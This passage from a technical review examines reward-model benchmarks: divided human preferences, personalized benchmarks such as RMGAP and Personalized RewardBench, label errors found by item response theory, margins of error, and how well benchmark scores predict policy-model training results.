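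Inferring one person's weights is also difficult. Pan and colleagues used up to four of each MultiPref rater's earlier choices on conflicting pairs to narrow the permitted weights. For 78 of the 80 raters, at least one set of weights fitted all these choices. The narrower ranges resolved 110 later comparisons that dominance could not. Of the 106 with a clear overall preference, the inferred weights favored the wrong answer in 16, or 15%.

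Part of the difficulty may be that people do not always use the same weights. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* treats the weights as dependent on the prompt and the two answers, so a rater might put caution first for a medical question and ignore it for a poem. Weights fitted to a whole dataset average over these changes and over disagreements between raters.

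## Benchmarks for people who want different answers

People can apply the same criterion and still want different answers. One person who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace may want a page of advice, while another wants two sentences. A benchmark with one label per pair of answers has to count one of these preferences as wrong.

### How reward models score divided opinion

In *Diverging Preferences*, first released in 2024, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. They used the individual judgements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, which has three to five judgements on each of about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had a strong preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

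They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten types. The table shows six of them. Disagreement over a single pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on choosing a necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" gets a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
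| Taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | One answer contains a mistake that some annotators missed or forgave | 14% | 24% |
| Wording of refusals | Two refusals that differ in tone | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste and unclear prompts, and few from annotators' mistakes. Their percentages are rough because they inferred the causes from the texts. For example, two answers can differ in length even if people disagreed about them for another reason.

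Reward models scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. For one model, trained on HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences in both directions, and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. An LLM judge did no better on MultiPref, where it picked a winner in 76.0% of the most divided pairs and 73.1% of those on which annotators agreed. Training on such scores pushes a policy model towards one group's favourite answer almost as strongly as towards an answer that everyone prefers.

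### Predicting the spread of opinion

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose is a reward model that returns two numbers for each answer, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The mean estimates how good people find the answer on average, and σ estimates how much they differ. The difference in reward between answers A and B then follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

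The correlation ρ applies only during training and is higher when more annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations so that the predicted share of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

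Suppose answers A and B both have a mean of 3, and ρ is 0. If σ is 0.3 for each, the formula predicts that 76% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a strong preference. If σ is 1.5 for each, it predicts that only 19% will call a tie, while 24% will strongly prefer A and another 24% will strongly prefer B. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal scores in both cases.

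Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well reward models detect divided pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between scores as the sign of division. On MultiPref, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels got 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. The new model got 0.615, with nearly the same pairwise accuracy (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the share of people giving each rating from 1 to 5 got 0.648.

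These gains are real but small. At 0.615, the model still gets nearly four in ten such comparisons wrong, but it was accurate enough to find some bad test items. The researchers used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, by predicted divisiveness. In 21 of the top 50, one model complied and another refused, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time.

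Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divided items from general benchmarks. Three later benchmarks keep them and try to specify what the person wants.

### Three ways to make the answer depend on the person

Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, express the person's wishes as written criteria. They began with 10,794 comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) on creative and everyday requests. GPT-4o read both answers in each comparison and wrote one set of criteria favoring the first and another favoring the second, so each comparison gives two test items with opposite labels.

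Suppose someone asks for ideas for a weekend in Lisbon and gets a long answer and a short one. The short answer is right if the criterion is a preference for "concise responses that are easy to read", and the long one is right if it is a preference for "in-depth exploration and detailed analysis". Both criteria come from the researchers' own leaderboard, which ranks 12 language models on a set of 522 prompts called DailyBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first for concise answers and last for depth, and DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse.

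In a test without criteria, seven reward models predicted LMArena votes that had been held back from training. They scored between 60.0% and 68.7%, a narrower range than their 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Guessing would score 50%. The paper also calls this test DailyBench, although it uses different data from the 522 prompts.

*Personalized RewardBench* uses a separate rubric for each user. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, a collection of real users' questions, each with a list of points that the user wanted the answer to cover. They prompted Gemini 3 Flash to write a chosen answer that covered those points and a rejected answer that avoided them. Both prompts included the user's earlier posts.

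One user asks, "Bored with PhD - should I tell my supervisor?" The rubric includes communication with the supervisor and the effect on productivity. The chosen answer suggests talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a change of direction. The rejected answer suggests moving the research towards a newer discipline and barely mentions the supervisor.

By default, the reward models see neither the rubric nor the user's history. Guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, averaging 74.6% across the three domains and scoring 75.9% in its strongest.

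Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, put the preference in the prompt itself. For each of 1,097 requests, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four and wrote a new prompt to suit each one, along with two paraphrases. One request is for a definition of armed robbery:

| Tailored prompt | Right answer |
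|---|---|
| A definition for legal documents in a criminal case | Two formal sentences |
| An explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop | A long, chatty explanation with examples |
| The basics for someone who has never heard of it | A short, informal explanation |
| A detailed legal analysis of the offence and its penalties | A long, formal explanation |

All four answers are candidates for every prompt, so guessing gives a best-of-N accuracy of 25%. The best of 24 models, Qwen3-235B used as a judge, reached 49.3%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a much smaller ordinary reward model, reached 49.2%.

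In Personalized RewardBench, each question has only one label, so a reward model with a fixed preference can score well above chance. RMGAP avoids this problem. Each answer is right for one of the four prompts, so a model that always favours the same answer would score exactly 25%, and a model can score higher only by responding to the prompt. Jia and colleagues' paired criteria work the same way, and a model they trained without showing it the criteria averaged exactly 50% over the two directions.

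The same design affects RMGAP's consistency measure, the share of cases in which a model ranks the four answers identically for all three versions of a prompt. A model that scored answers without using the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so high consistency doesn't imply high accuracy. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO, for example, had a consistency of 58.8% but an accuracy of 31.1%. Qwen3-235B had the highest accuracy but a consistency of 16.3%, compared with 58.0% for the Skywork model.

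### Weak models or missing information

A low score can mean that the model judged badly or that it had no information about what the person wanted. The three benchmarks differ in what information they give the model.

| Test | Model knows what the person wants | Guessing | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena votes, no criteria | No | 50% | 68.7% |
| LMArena comparisons, criteria stated | Yes | 50% | 97.3% |
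| Personalized RewardBench, default | No | 50% | 74.6% |
| Personalized RewardBench, rubric stated | Yes | 50% | 98.5% |
| RMGAP | Yes, through the prompt | 25% | 49.3% |

Most errors on Personalized RewardBench come from missing information. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the rubric and the user's history, its average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 98.5%. That result is close to a best case because the same model had written the answers to fit or avoid those rubrics.

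The default score may not measure personalization. A model that knows nothing about the user can beat chance only if the chosen answers are also better by general standards or recognizable in some other way. In the PhD example, the rejected answer largely fails to address the question, which anyone could notice. Human raters also gave the rejected answers lower marks for general helpfulness, 4.30 against 4.97 out of 5 in one domain. Simple classifiers that used only style, such as the frequency of common words, identified the chosen answer 61% to 65% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, and many of the reward models scored only a few points higher, though Ma and colleagues treat the result as evidence that style is not a shortcut.

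A fairer test of personalization would check whether the model can infer a user's preferences from their history. Ordinary reward models did worse when Ma and colleagues added the history to the prompt. Using a separate model trained to predict a rubric from the history reversed this drop in performance and often produced a small gain.

The LMArena results are harder to interpret. Jia and colleagues suggest that reward models cannot predict more than 70% of the votes correctly because human raters agree only 70% to 80% of the time. But a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two people agree. If 80% of people prefer one answer, always choosing it gives 80% accuracy, while two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). With an agreement rate of 70% to 80%, the highest possible accuracy could be anywhere from 70% to 89%. So the reward models may have room to improve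 even without knowing who voted.

When given the criteria, GPT-4.1 scored between 88% and 96%, and a 4-billion-parameter model that Jia and colleagues trained for the task averaged 97.3%. GPT-4o had written the criteria after seeing both answers, so they fit each pair unusually well. A real user would state a preference before seeing the answers, and it might not distinguish between them. GPT-4.1's score fell to about 72% when the researchers replaced some criteria with ones that favored the other answer.

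The trained model's score also depends on reading both answers together. A version that scored each answer separately, as an ordinary reward model does, averaged only 76% with the same criteria. A model can apply a person's criteria poorly even when they are clearly stated.

RMGAP gives the strongest evidence of weakness in reward models, because its prompts describe what the person needs. Some of the errors may still come from the items. The fourth armed robbery prompt asks about common methods and the reasons for heavy sentences, and the answer labelled correct barely covers either. It is probably still the best of the four, but only because the others fit the request even less. Human scores on the same items would show how much of the remaining gap is due to the models.

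*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides such a comparison on 800 pairs from a Chinese AI assistant. The labels come from the users' own behaviour, such as which of two answers they selected. The researchers tested models with and without a short user profile, which included details such as age, education, region and how heavily the person uses AI. Ten annotators who did not see the profiles matched the users' choices 82.7% of the time. Without profiles, the best general-purpose LLM judge matched 65.3% of the choices, and a model trained on users' choices matched 76.9%. Adding the profile raised the trained model's agreement to 81.9%.

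Given the same information, the general-purpose judges trailed people by 17 points, which suggests weak judgement. The size of that gap is uncertain because people had also verified the pairs, which may have removed some where an outsider would disagree with the user. On pairs that differed in style, the profiles raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 points across 19 models, but they made little difference on other pairs.

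### The average person or each person

The case for predicting an average is strongest when a system does not know who is asking and so has to give everyone the same answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the natural goal is then the highest average reward across types of user. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the users' rewards give a well-defined result.

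Choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten points to all of one group's scores could change which group looks worst off without changing anyone's choices, so a rule such as "help the worst-off group" would depend on an arbitrary number. Averaging the groups' scores avoids this problem, because the ten points raise every answer's average equally.

There is also a practical argument for shared reward models. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that a shared model can pool everyone's judgements, while a personal one has to learn from the few that its user provides. Shared standards also make a system easier to audit.

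However, standard training on anonymous votes does not produce the average. Shirali and colleagues give the example of three equal-sized groups who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B's reward | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C's reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Share of votes won against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

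The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins the most votes, because a vote does not record how much someone cares. Standard training ranks answers by their share of votes, so it would put the medium summary first. That share also depends on which other answers the developers included. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the same failure to recover the average reward. Shirali and colleagues show that no number of anonymous votes is enough to recover it, though knowing which votes came from the same person helps.

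Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that if 60% of annotators want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a model trained on the pooled data will be direct with everyone. The problem grows with the number of preferences. With five independent preferences, each split 60 to 40, only 8% of people would be in the majority on all five. A model that adapts to each person could serve the other 92% better without serving the 8% any worse.

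Gârbacea accepts that personalization can enable manipulation and trap people in their existing views. The proposal is therefore to let style, length, format and technical level vary between users, but not factual accuracy or protection from harm. Personalization within these limits would still address many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, since length and formatting were among their most common causes, but it would not settle disagreements about refusals.

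The evidence that current systems can deliver these benefits is weak. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), real people judged personalized answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, although LLM judges widely rated them better. Reward models trained on the human ratings matched them only modestly. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a judge given a description of the user chose among candidate answers almost at random, and that a judge without the description did no worse. Tests with better results often use simulated users. One common benchmark creates them by combining existing reward models in different proportions (*Using Context Is Not Enough*, 2026).

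Predicting the spread of opinion doesn't require data about each user. It can't show what a particular person wants, but it can show when the average is a poor guide and the system should ask. Current LLM judges would discourage asking. *Diverging Preferences* had a judge rate responses to unclear requests. Responses that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while those that asked the user to clarify averaged 6.94. A policy model trained on these ratings would learn to guess what people want instead of asking them.

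## Label errors and small test sets

A reward model can also lose points because a label is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such errors in seven benchmarks. Four test reward models or LLM judges: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests of maths and science. Land also co-authored RewardBench 2.

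### How the audit finds suspect labels

Item response theory comes from the study of human exams. It uses the record of who got which question right to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the audit, 114 models took the exam, and the formula was

P(model matches the label) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models match the label with probability c, and very strong ones with probability d. A hard item with a correct label has a high b, but its d is still close to 1.

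If an item's label is wrong, stronger models should match it less often. Land and Bikel therefore fitted two curves to each item, one with d = 1, which can only rise with ability, and one with d = 0, which can only fall. The method flags an item if the falling curve fits better.

The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. GPT-5.4 judged the labels after reading arguments from models on both sides. It called 81% of the flagged items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. "Subjective" here means that both answers are acceptable. The four reward-model and judge benchmarks supplied 842 of the flagged items, so the rate among those must be between 81% and 84%. The method misses many bad labels, since 3% of the unflagged items is about 550.

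| Part of the benchmark | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat, Hard | 349 | 32% |
| RM-Bench chat, Normal | 326 | 13% |
| RM-Bench maths, Hard | 1,385 | 3% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 112 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 380 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | 328 | 7% |
| The three multiple-choice tests | 6,322 | 0.5% |

One flagged prompt in the RewardBench 2 safety set is a request for the script of a *Game of Thrones* episode. The answer labelled correct is a refusal on copyright grounds, while one labelled wrong contains a short fan-fiction outline. Land and Bikel call this a mislabel because the request is not a safety concern, although a developer with a strict copyright policy might disagree. They class another item, a request for the McDonald's Big Mac sauce recipe, as subjective. Both the answer labelled correct and its closest rival contain a reasonable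 copycat recipe.

### Why subtle and conflicting pairs attract flags

When two answers differ in only one detail, a single mistake about that detail can reverse the label. In one RM-Bench coding item, the program should return two counts. The answer labeled correct puts them in parentheses, which in JavaScript returns only the second. The unit tests did not detect the error. In another item, the two answers contain identical code, so the label is arbitrary.

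Pairs with conflicting criteria are flagged for a different reason. In RM-Bench, the share of chat pairs flagged rises from 13% in the Normal set to 32% in the Hard set, where the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one. Both sets contain the same planted errors, so wrong facts in the labels can't explain the rise. In one pair, for a prompt asking how to make escargot, the answer labelled correct is a one-sentence summary and the other is a full recipe with measurements and an oven temperature. Every general-purpose model in the audit preferred the recipe.

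Land and Bikel call the escargot label wrong, but whether it is depends on how much weight completeness should get relative to accuracy. They told the models to prioritize "level of detail", among other qualities, whereas RM-Bench was designed to test factual errors. Many of these labels are better described as disputed than wrong. Still, a judge that disagreed with the label on every flagged Hard chat pair could score at most 68% on the Hard chat subset.

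### Valid items that look like errors

Model disagreement can also flag hard items with correct labels. GPQA Diamond includes only graduate-level science questions that two expert validators answered correctly. The method flagged six of its 165 questions. On these, weak models answered almost at random and strong models converged on a plausible wrong option, which produces the same falling curve as a bad label. Land and Bikel assumed the GPQA labels were right, so a few of the six labels could be wrong.

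Deleting every flagged item would remove the evidence of any mistakes that strong models share. LLM judges share some mistakes, such as preferring a more polished but worse answer. GPT-5.4 may have the same biases, so its verdicts are not a fully independent check. Land and Bikel manually read the items with the strongest signals and recommend treating the flags as a list for people to review.

Wrong labels can also show that a high score is suspect. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top reward model on both RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 in 2025, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for other reward models. Better judgement would not explain that difference. Land and Bikel suggest that the model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers optimized for them, but the data are not public. About a tenth of the RewardBench 2 items examined were flagged.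 If the 40-point gap applied to all the flagged items, it would account for roughly four points of the model's score on that benchmark.

### What "chosen" means in PKU-SafeRLHF

A correct label can still be easy to misread. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the answer chosen as safer may still be unsafe. Ji and colleagues told annotators to pick the safer answer even when both had the same severity level, unless the two were very similar. In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal classified information from a government database. Both answers recommend phishing emails and are labeled "severe harm", but one is still marked as the more harmless.

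Most pairs in the dataset are like this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of them, and GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen answers unsafe. The true share may be higher, because when GPT-4o-mini was tested on 200 answers to other prompts, it agreed with people 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful answers it had judged safe.

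Figures from Kumar and colleagues imply that both answers are unsafe in about 82% of pairs, so the safety labels mostly rank degrees of harm. Only the chosen answer is safe in 16% of pairs, both are safe in about 2%, and only the rejected answer is safe in about 0.3%. These figures do not support their description of the labels as effectively inverted.

High accuracy on these pairs therefore doesn't show that a reward model prefers safe answers, and neither does the harmlessness accuracy used to compute ICRM's hypervolume of 0.40. To check whether an answer is safe, a developer can use the dataset's separate safe-or-unsafe label.

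### How far raters agree

Even careful raters disagree, which limits the accuracy any reward model can reach. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately and compared this with asking for one overall preference. Agreement was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, but 61.65% on the overall preference, perhaps because raters also weighed the two criteria differently.

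As with the LMArena votes, an agreement rate A gives only a range for the highest possible accuracy. If each label comes from one rater, that maximum ranges from A, when raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, to (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2, when the majority is equally large on every pair.

| What raters judged | Agreement | Ceiling on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 69.00% | 69% to 81% |
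| Safety | 66.53% | 67% to 79% |
| Overall preference | 61.65% | 62% to 74% |

Over three rounds of training, Dai and colleagues' helpfulness models scored between 75.7% and 78.1% on test pairs, and their safety models scored between 74.2% and 76.1%. If the accuracy ceilings apply to those test pairs, the models had little room left to improve. Labels based on several raters' votes would raise the ceilings.

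For PKU-SafeRLHF, a later project from the same team, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 82% to 88% between groups of reviewers, including GPT-4. However, the annotators saw GPT-4's suggested labels, which may have raised agreement.

### The error from a small number of prompts

A benchmark also contains only a sample of the prompts it could have used. For an accuracy p on n independent prompts, the usual 95% margin of error is

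margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At 90% accuracy on RM-Bench's 157 harmless prompts, this is 1.96 × √(0.09/157), or 4.7 points. The interval runs from about 85% to 95%.

| Test set | Prompts | Margin at 90% | Margin at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions, as used in *Beyond Rubrics* | 60 | ±7.6 | ±12.4 |
| RM-Bench chat | 129 | ±5.2 | ±8.5 |
| RM-Bench harmless prompts | 157 | ±4.7 | ±7.7 |
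| RM-Bench harmful prompts | 284 | ±3.5 | ±5.7 |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 495 | ±2.6 | ±4.3 |

The formula fails near 100% accuracy. It would give a reward model that gets all 157 prompts right a margin of zero, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 97.6% to 100%.

Comparing two reward models prompt by prompt is more precise than comparing their averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) credits this advice to Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Suppose one model gets 141 of 157 prompts right and another gets 135, a lead of 3.8 points. If the two scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that lead is ±7.2 points. If the models are instead compared prompt by prompt and differ on only ten, with eight favoring the first model and two the second, the margin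 is ±3.9 points, which still does not quite rule out a tie.

### Nine comparisons of one prompt

RM-Bench makes nine pairs from each prompt, so the 157 harmless prompts give 1,413 comparisons. Using 1,413 in the formula reduces the margin to ±1.6 points, but this is usually too small because the nine pairs share one prompt and only six answers. A reward model that treats a question about a video game as a request for violence may get all nine wrong for the same reason.

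If ρ is the average correlation between results on the same prompt, the comparisons are worth

effective number = 9n / (1 + 8ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.5, the 1,413 comparisons count as 283 and the margin is ±3.5. With ρ = 1, they count as 157. The correlation can also be low or negative, because a model that follows style passes the Easy version of a prompt and fails the Hard one. The simplest solution is to average the nine results for each prompt and calculate the error from the 157 averages.

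Another solution is to resample whole prompts, keeping all nine results together, and see how much the score varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does this with paraphrases of the same question. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that errors can be more than three times the naive figure when a test samples the same item repeatedly.

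### Carrying the error through to a hypervolume

Hypervolume, the area of outcomes that a set of results matches or beats, inherits the error of both accuracies. For one setting with accuracies x and y, the area is xy, and its margin is approximately

margin of xy = √((y × margin of x)² + (x × margin of y)²)

With 90% on both of RM-Bench's safety subsets, the hypervolume is 0.81 ± 0.05.

The invented frontier of five settings in the hypervolume section had an area of 0.853. The margin on that area is about 0.03 if the errors at the five settings are unrelated, and about 0.05 if they rise and fall together. The larger figure is more realistic when every setting uses the same prompts.

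These margins matter for the small differences in Hong and colleagues' results, such as ICRM's rise in hypervolume from below 0.95 to above 0.98 with more examples. A single setting with 98% on both subsets would have a hypervolume of 0.96 ± 0.03, so the error is about as large as the smallest gain those figures allow. The comparison is more precise than this error suggests, because the same prompts are used throughout. Resampling the prompts and recalculating both hypervolumes each time would show how much more precise it is.

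### What to report with a score

A useful report might give an accuracy of 90% (85% to 95%) on the 157 harmless prompts and 96% (94% to 98%) on the 284 harmful ones, averaged over three training runs, and note that guessing would score 50%.

The number of runs matters because an interval computed over prompts does not include the variation between training runs. Kumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO three times, changing only the random seed. Across the three runs, accuracy on held-out preference pairs had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the trained models gave harmful responses 45.9% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points.

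Evaluators should also report how often raters agreed and how many labels are in dispute, because adding prompts does not correct bad labels. If 5% of the pairs in a test set are labeled wrong, a perfect reward model will score about 95%, however large the set is.

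## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

Developers often use a benchmark to choose a reward model before they pay for training. This helps only if higher-scoring reward models also select better answers or train better policy models. Researchers test this by using several reward models for selection or training and correlating the results with the benchmark scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship in which results rise with scores, 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which results fall as scores rise.

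### Selecting answers

The largest test, by Malik and colleagues, used best-of-N sampling. The language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard benchmarks of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall, and each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest. The quality of a reward model's picks had a correlation of 0.87 with its average score on RewardBench 2.

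Scores in the Factuality domain predicted the results best. Maths scores predicted results on the maths and coding tests especially well. Focus and Ties scores predicted results less well, probably because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

Malik and colleagues chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got more of their 16 answers right, so the choice of reward model made less difference. The 0.87 therefore applies to a model that often fails, and benchmark scores may predict much less for one that usually succeeds.

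### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine of the reward models were built from Tulu models and trained on Tulu preference data. Training with these nine raised the average to between 59.5 and 60.7, although their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8% to 68.5%. The best trained model came from the reward model with the second-lowest RewardBench 2 score of the nine.

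The three reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They were also the best three at selecting answers, but the policy models trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, so sharing one was not enough for good PPO results. Two other reward models were trained from Tulu, but only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO training. The policy models trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5.

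Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of trained models as the policy model. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model. However, every run trained the same policy model. Training a Llama Instruct policy model with both kinds of reward model would show whether the Llama-based ones were mismatched or just bad for training.

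The published results also cover Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a 2024 benchmark with two parts. One uses human votes from Chatbot Arena, and the other uses right and wrong answers to existing tests. The table shows correlations calculated from the individual results. The correlations labeled "14 models" exclude the three reward models that the researchers deliberately made bad.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N, 14 models | PPO, all 17 models | PPO, 14 models |
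|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, right and wrong answers | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

On four of the five scores, all three bad reward models rank below every decent one. On the fifth, the human-vote part of PPE, one bad model scores higher than six decent ones. Among the decent models, higher scores went with worse training results, mainly because the mismatched reward models scored so well. Within the nine matched reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and training results is −0.26, but the training results differ so little that the correlation could easily be noise.

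Very bad models can also inflate a best-of-N correlation. Among these 17 models, the correlation for RewardBench 2 drops from 0.91 to 0.65 without the three bad ones. The same effect may partly explain the 0.87 correlation across 113 models, since that set also covered a wide range of scores.

### Three smaller tests

Liu and colleagues write in the RM-Bench abstract that the benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy model performance. They report a correlation of 0.55 with a p-value of 0.07, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time. For the first RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21.

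Both figures come from only four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset. The p-values match a calculation with 12 data points, one for each model in each of three domains (maths, code and safety). But the three results from each model are not independent, and with four points a correlation of 0.55 would have a p-value of 0.45. Even with 12 independent points, the 95% intervals would be −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench, which overlap too much to tell which benchmark predicts better.

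Two other choices by Liu and colleagues may have strengthened the measured link between RM-Bench scores and the policy models' performance. They used Hard accuracy for maths and safety but Normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share one style. They also tested the policy models' safety partly on XSTest, which supplied some of RM-Bench's safety prompts.

In a second experiment with these reward models, Liu and colleagues measured how far each policy model's score on a chat benchmark fell when the scoring corrected for length and Markdown. Policy models relied less on style when their reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. This is what RM-Bench was designed to predict, but four reward models are too few to estimate how strong the relationship is.

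Ma and colleagues tested Personalized RewardBench with six reward models and a very small policy model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. An LLM judge graded the answers using each user's rubric. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalized test sets had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14. But with six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

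InternLM2-1.8B accounts for most of the disagreement. It had the lowest accuracy of the six reward models, at about 54%, but came second in both best-of-N and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are robust because each accuracy comes from about a thousand pairs. That many pairs makes each accuracy fairly precise, but it doesn't make up for having only six reward models.

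The PPO runs were also unstable. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the policy model's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 in one domain and fell from 0.14 to 0.02 in another. Training with two of the six reward models lowered the policy model's average score. Ma and colleagues used no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made such failures more likely.

The strongest correlations for separate criteria come from MRMBench, which tests whether a probe can read a criterion from a reward model's internal activations. Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models from two Llama models, on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, then used each reward model to train a policy model. For all six criteria, probe accuracy on the hard version of MRMBench correlated above 0.8 with the policy model's win rate.

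However, the ten reward models differ mainly in size and amount of training data. More data could improve both the probes and the policy models, so the number of training pairs might have predicted the win rates just as well. Showing that the criteria matter separately would require the correctness probe to predict a policy model's correctness better than the verbosity probe does.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

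Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, while training also uses the size of the gap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied this difference through reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that the policy model is likely to write. For one prompt,

reward variance = sum over answers of (probability of the answer) × (its score − average score)²

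The average score also weights each answer by its probability. Suppose a policy model writes three possible answers equally often.

| Answer | True quality | Score from reward model A | Score from reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2 |

Reward model A ranks all three pairs correctly. B puts the bad answer above the middling one, so its accuracy is 67%. But A's reward variance is only about 0.00007, compared with 0.19 for B.

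In the simplest kind of policy model, which has one adjustable number per answer, each answer's probability at first changes in proportion to its score minus the average score. Reward model A's average score is 0.51, so the three probabilities change in proportion to 0.01, 0 and −0.01. Multiplying these changes by the answers' true qualities (1, 0.5 and 0) and adding the results gives a gain of 0.01. Reward model B's average score is 0.4, so the changes are 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2, and the gain is 0.4. True quality therefore rises 40 times as fast with B, the less accurate reward model.

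Best-of-N sampling would return the good answer under either reward model, as long as the policy model had written it. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which answer is selected, so accuracy should predict the results of best-of-N sampling better than it predicts the results of training.

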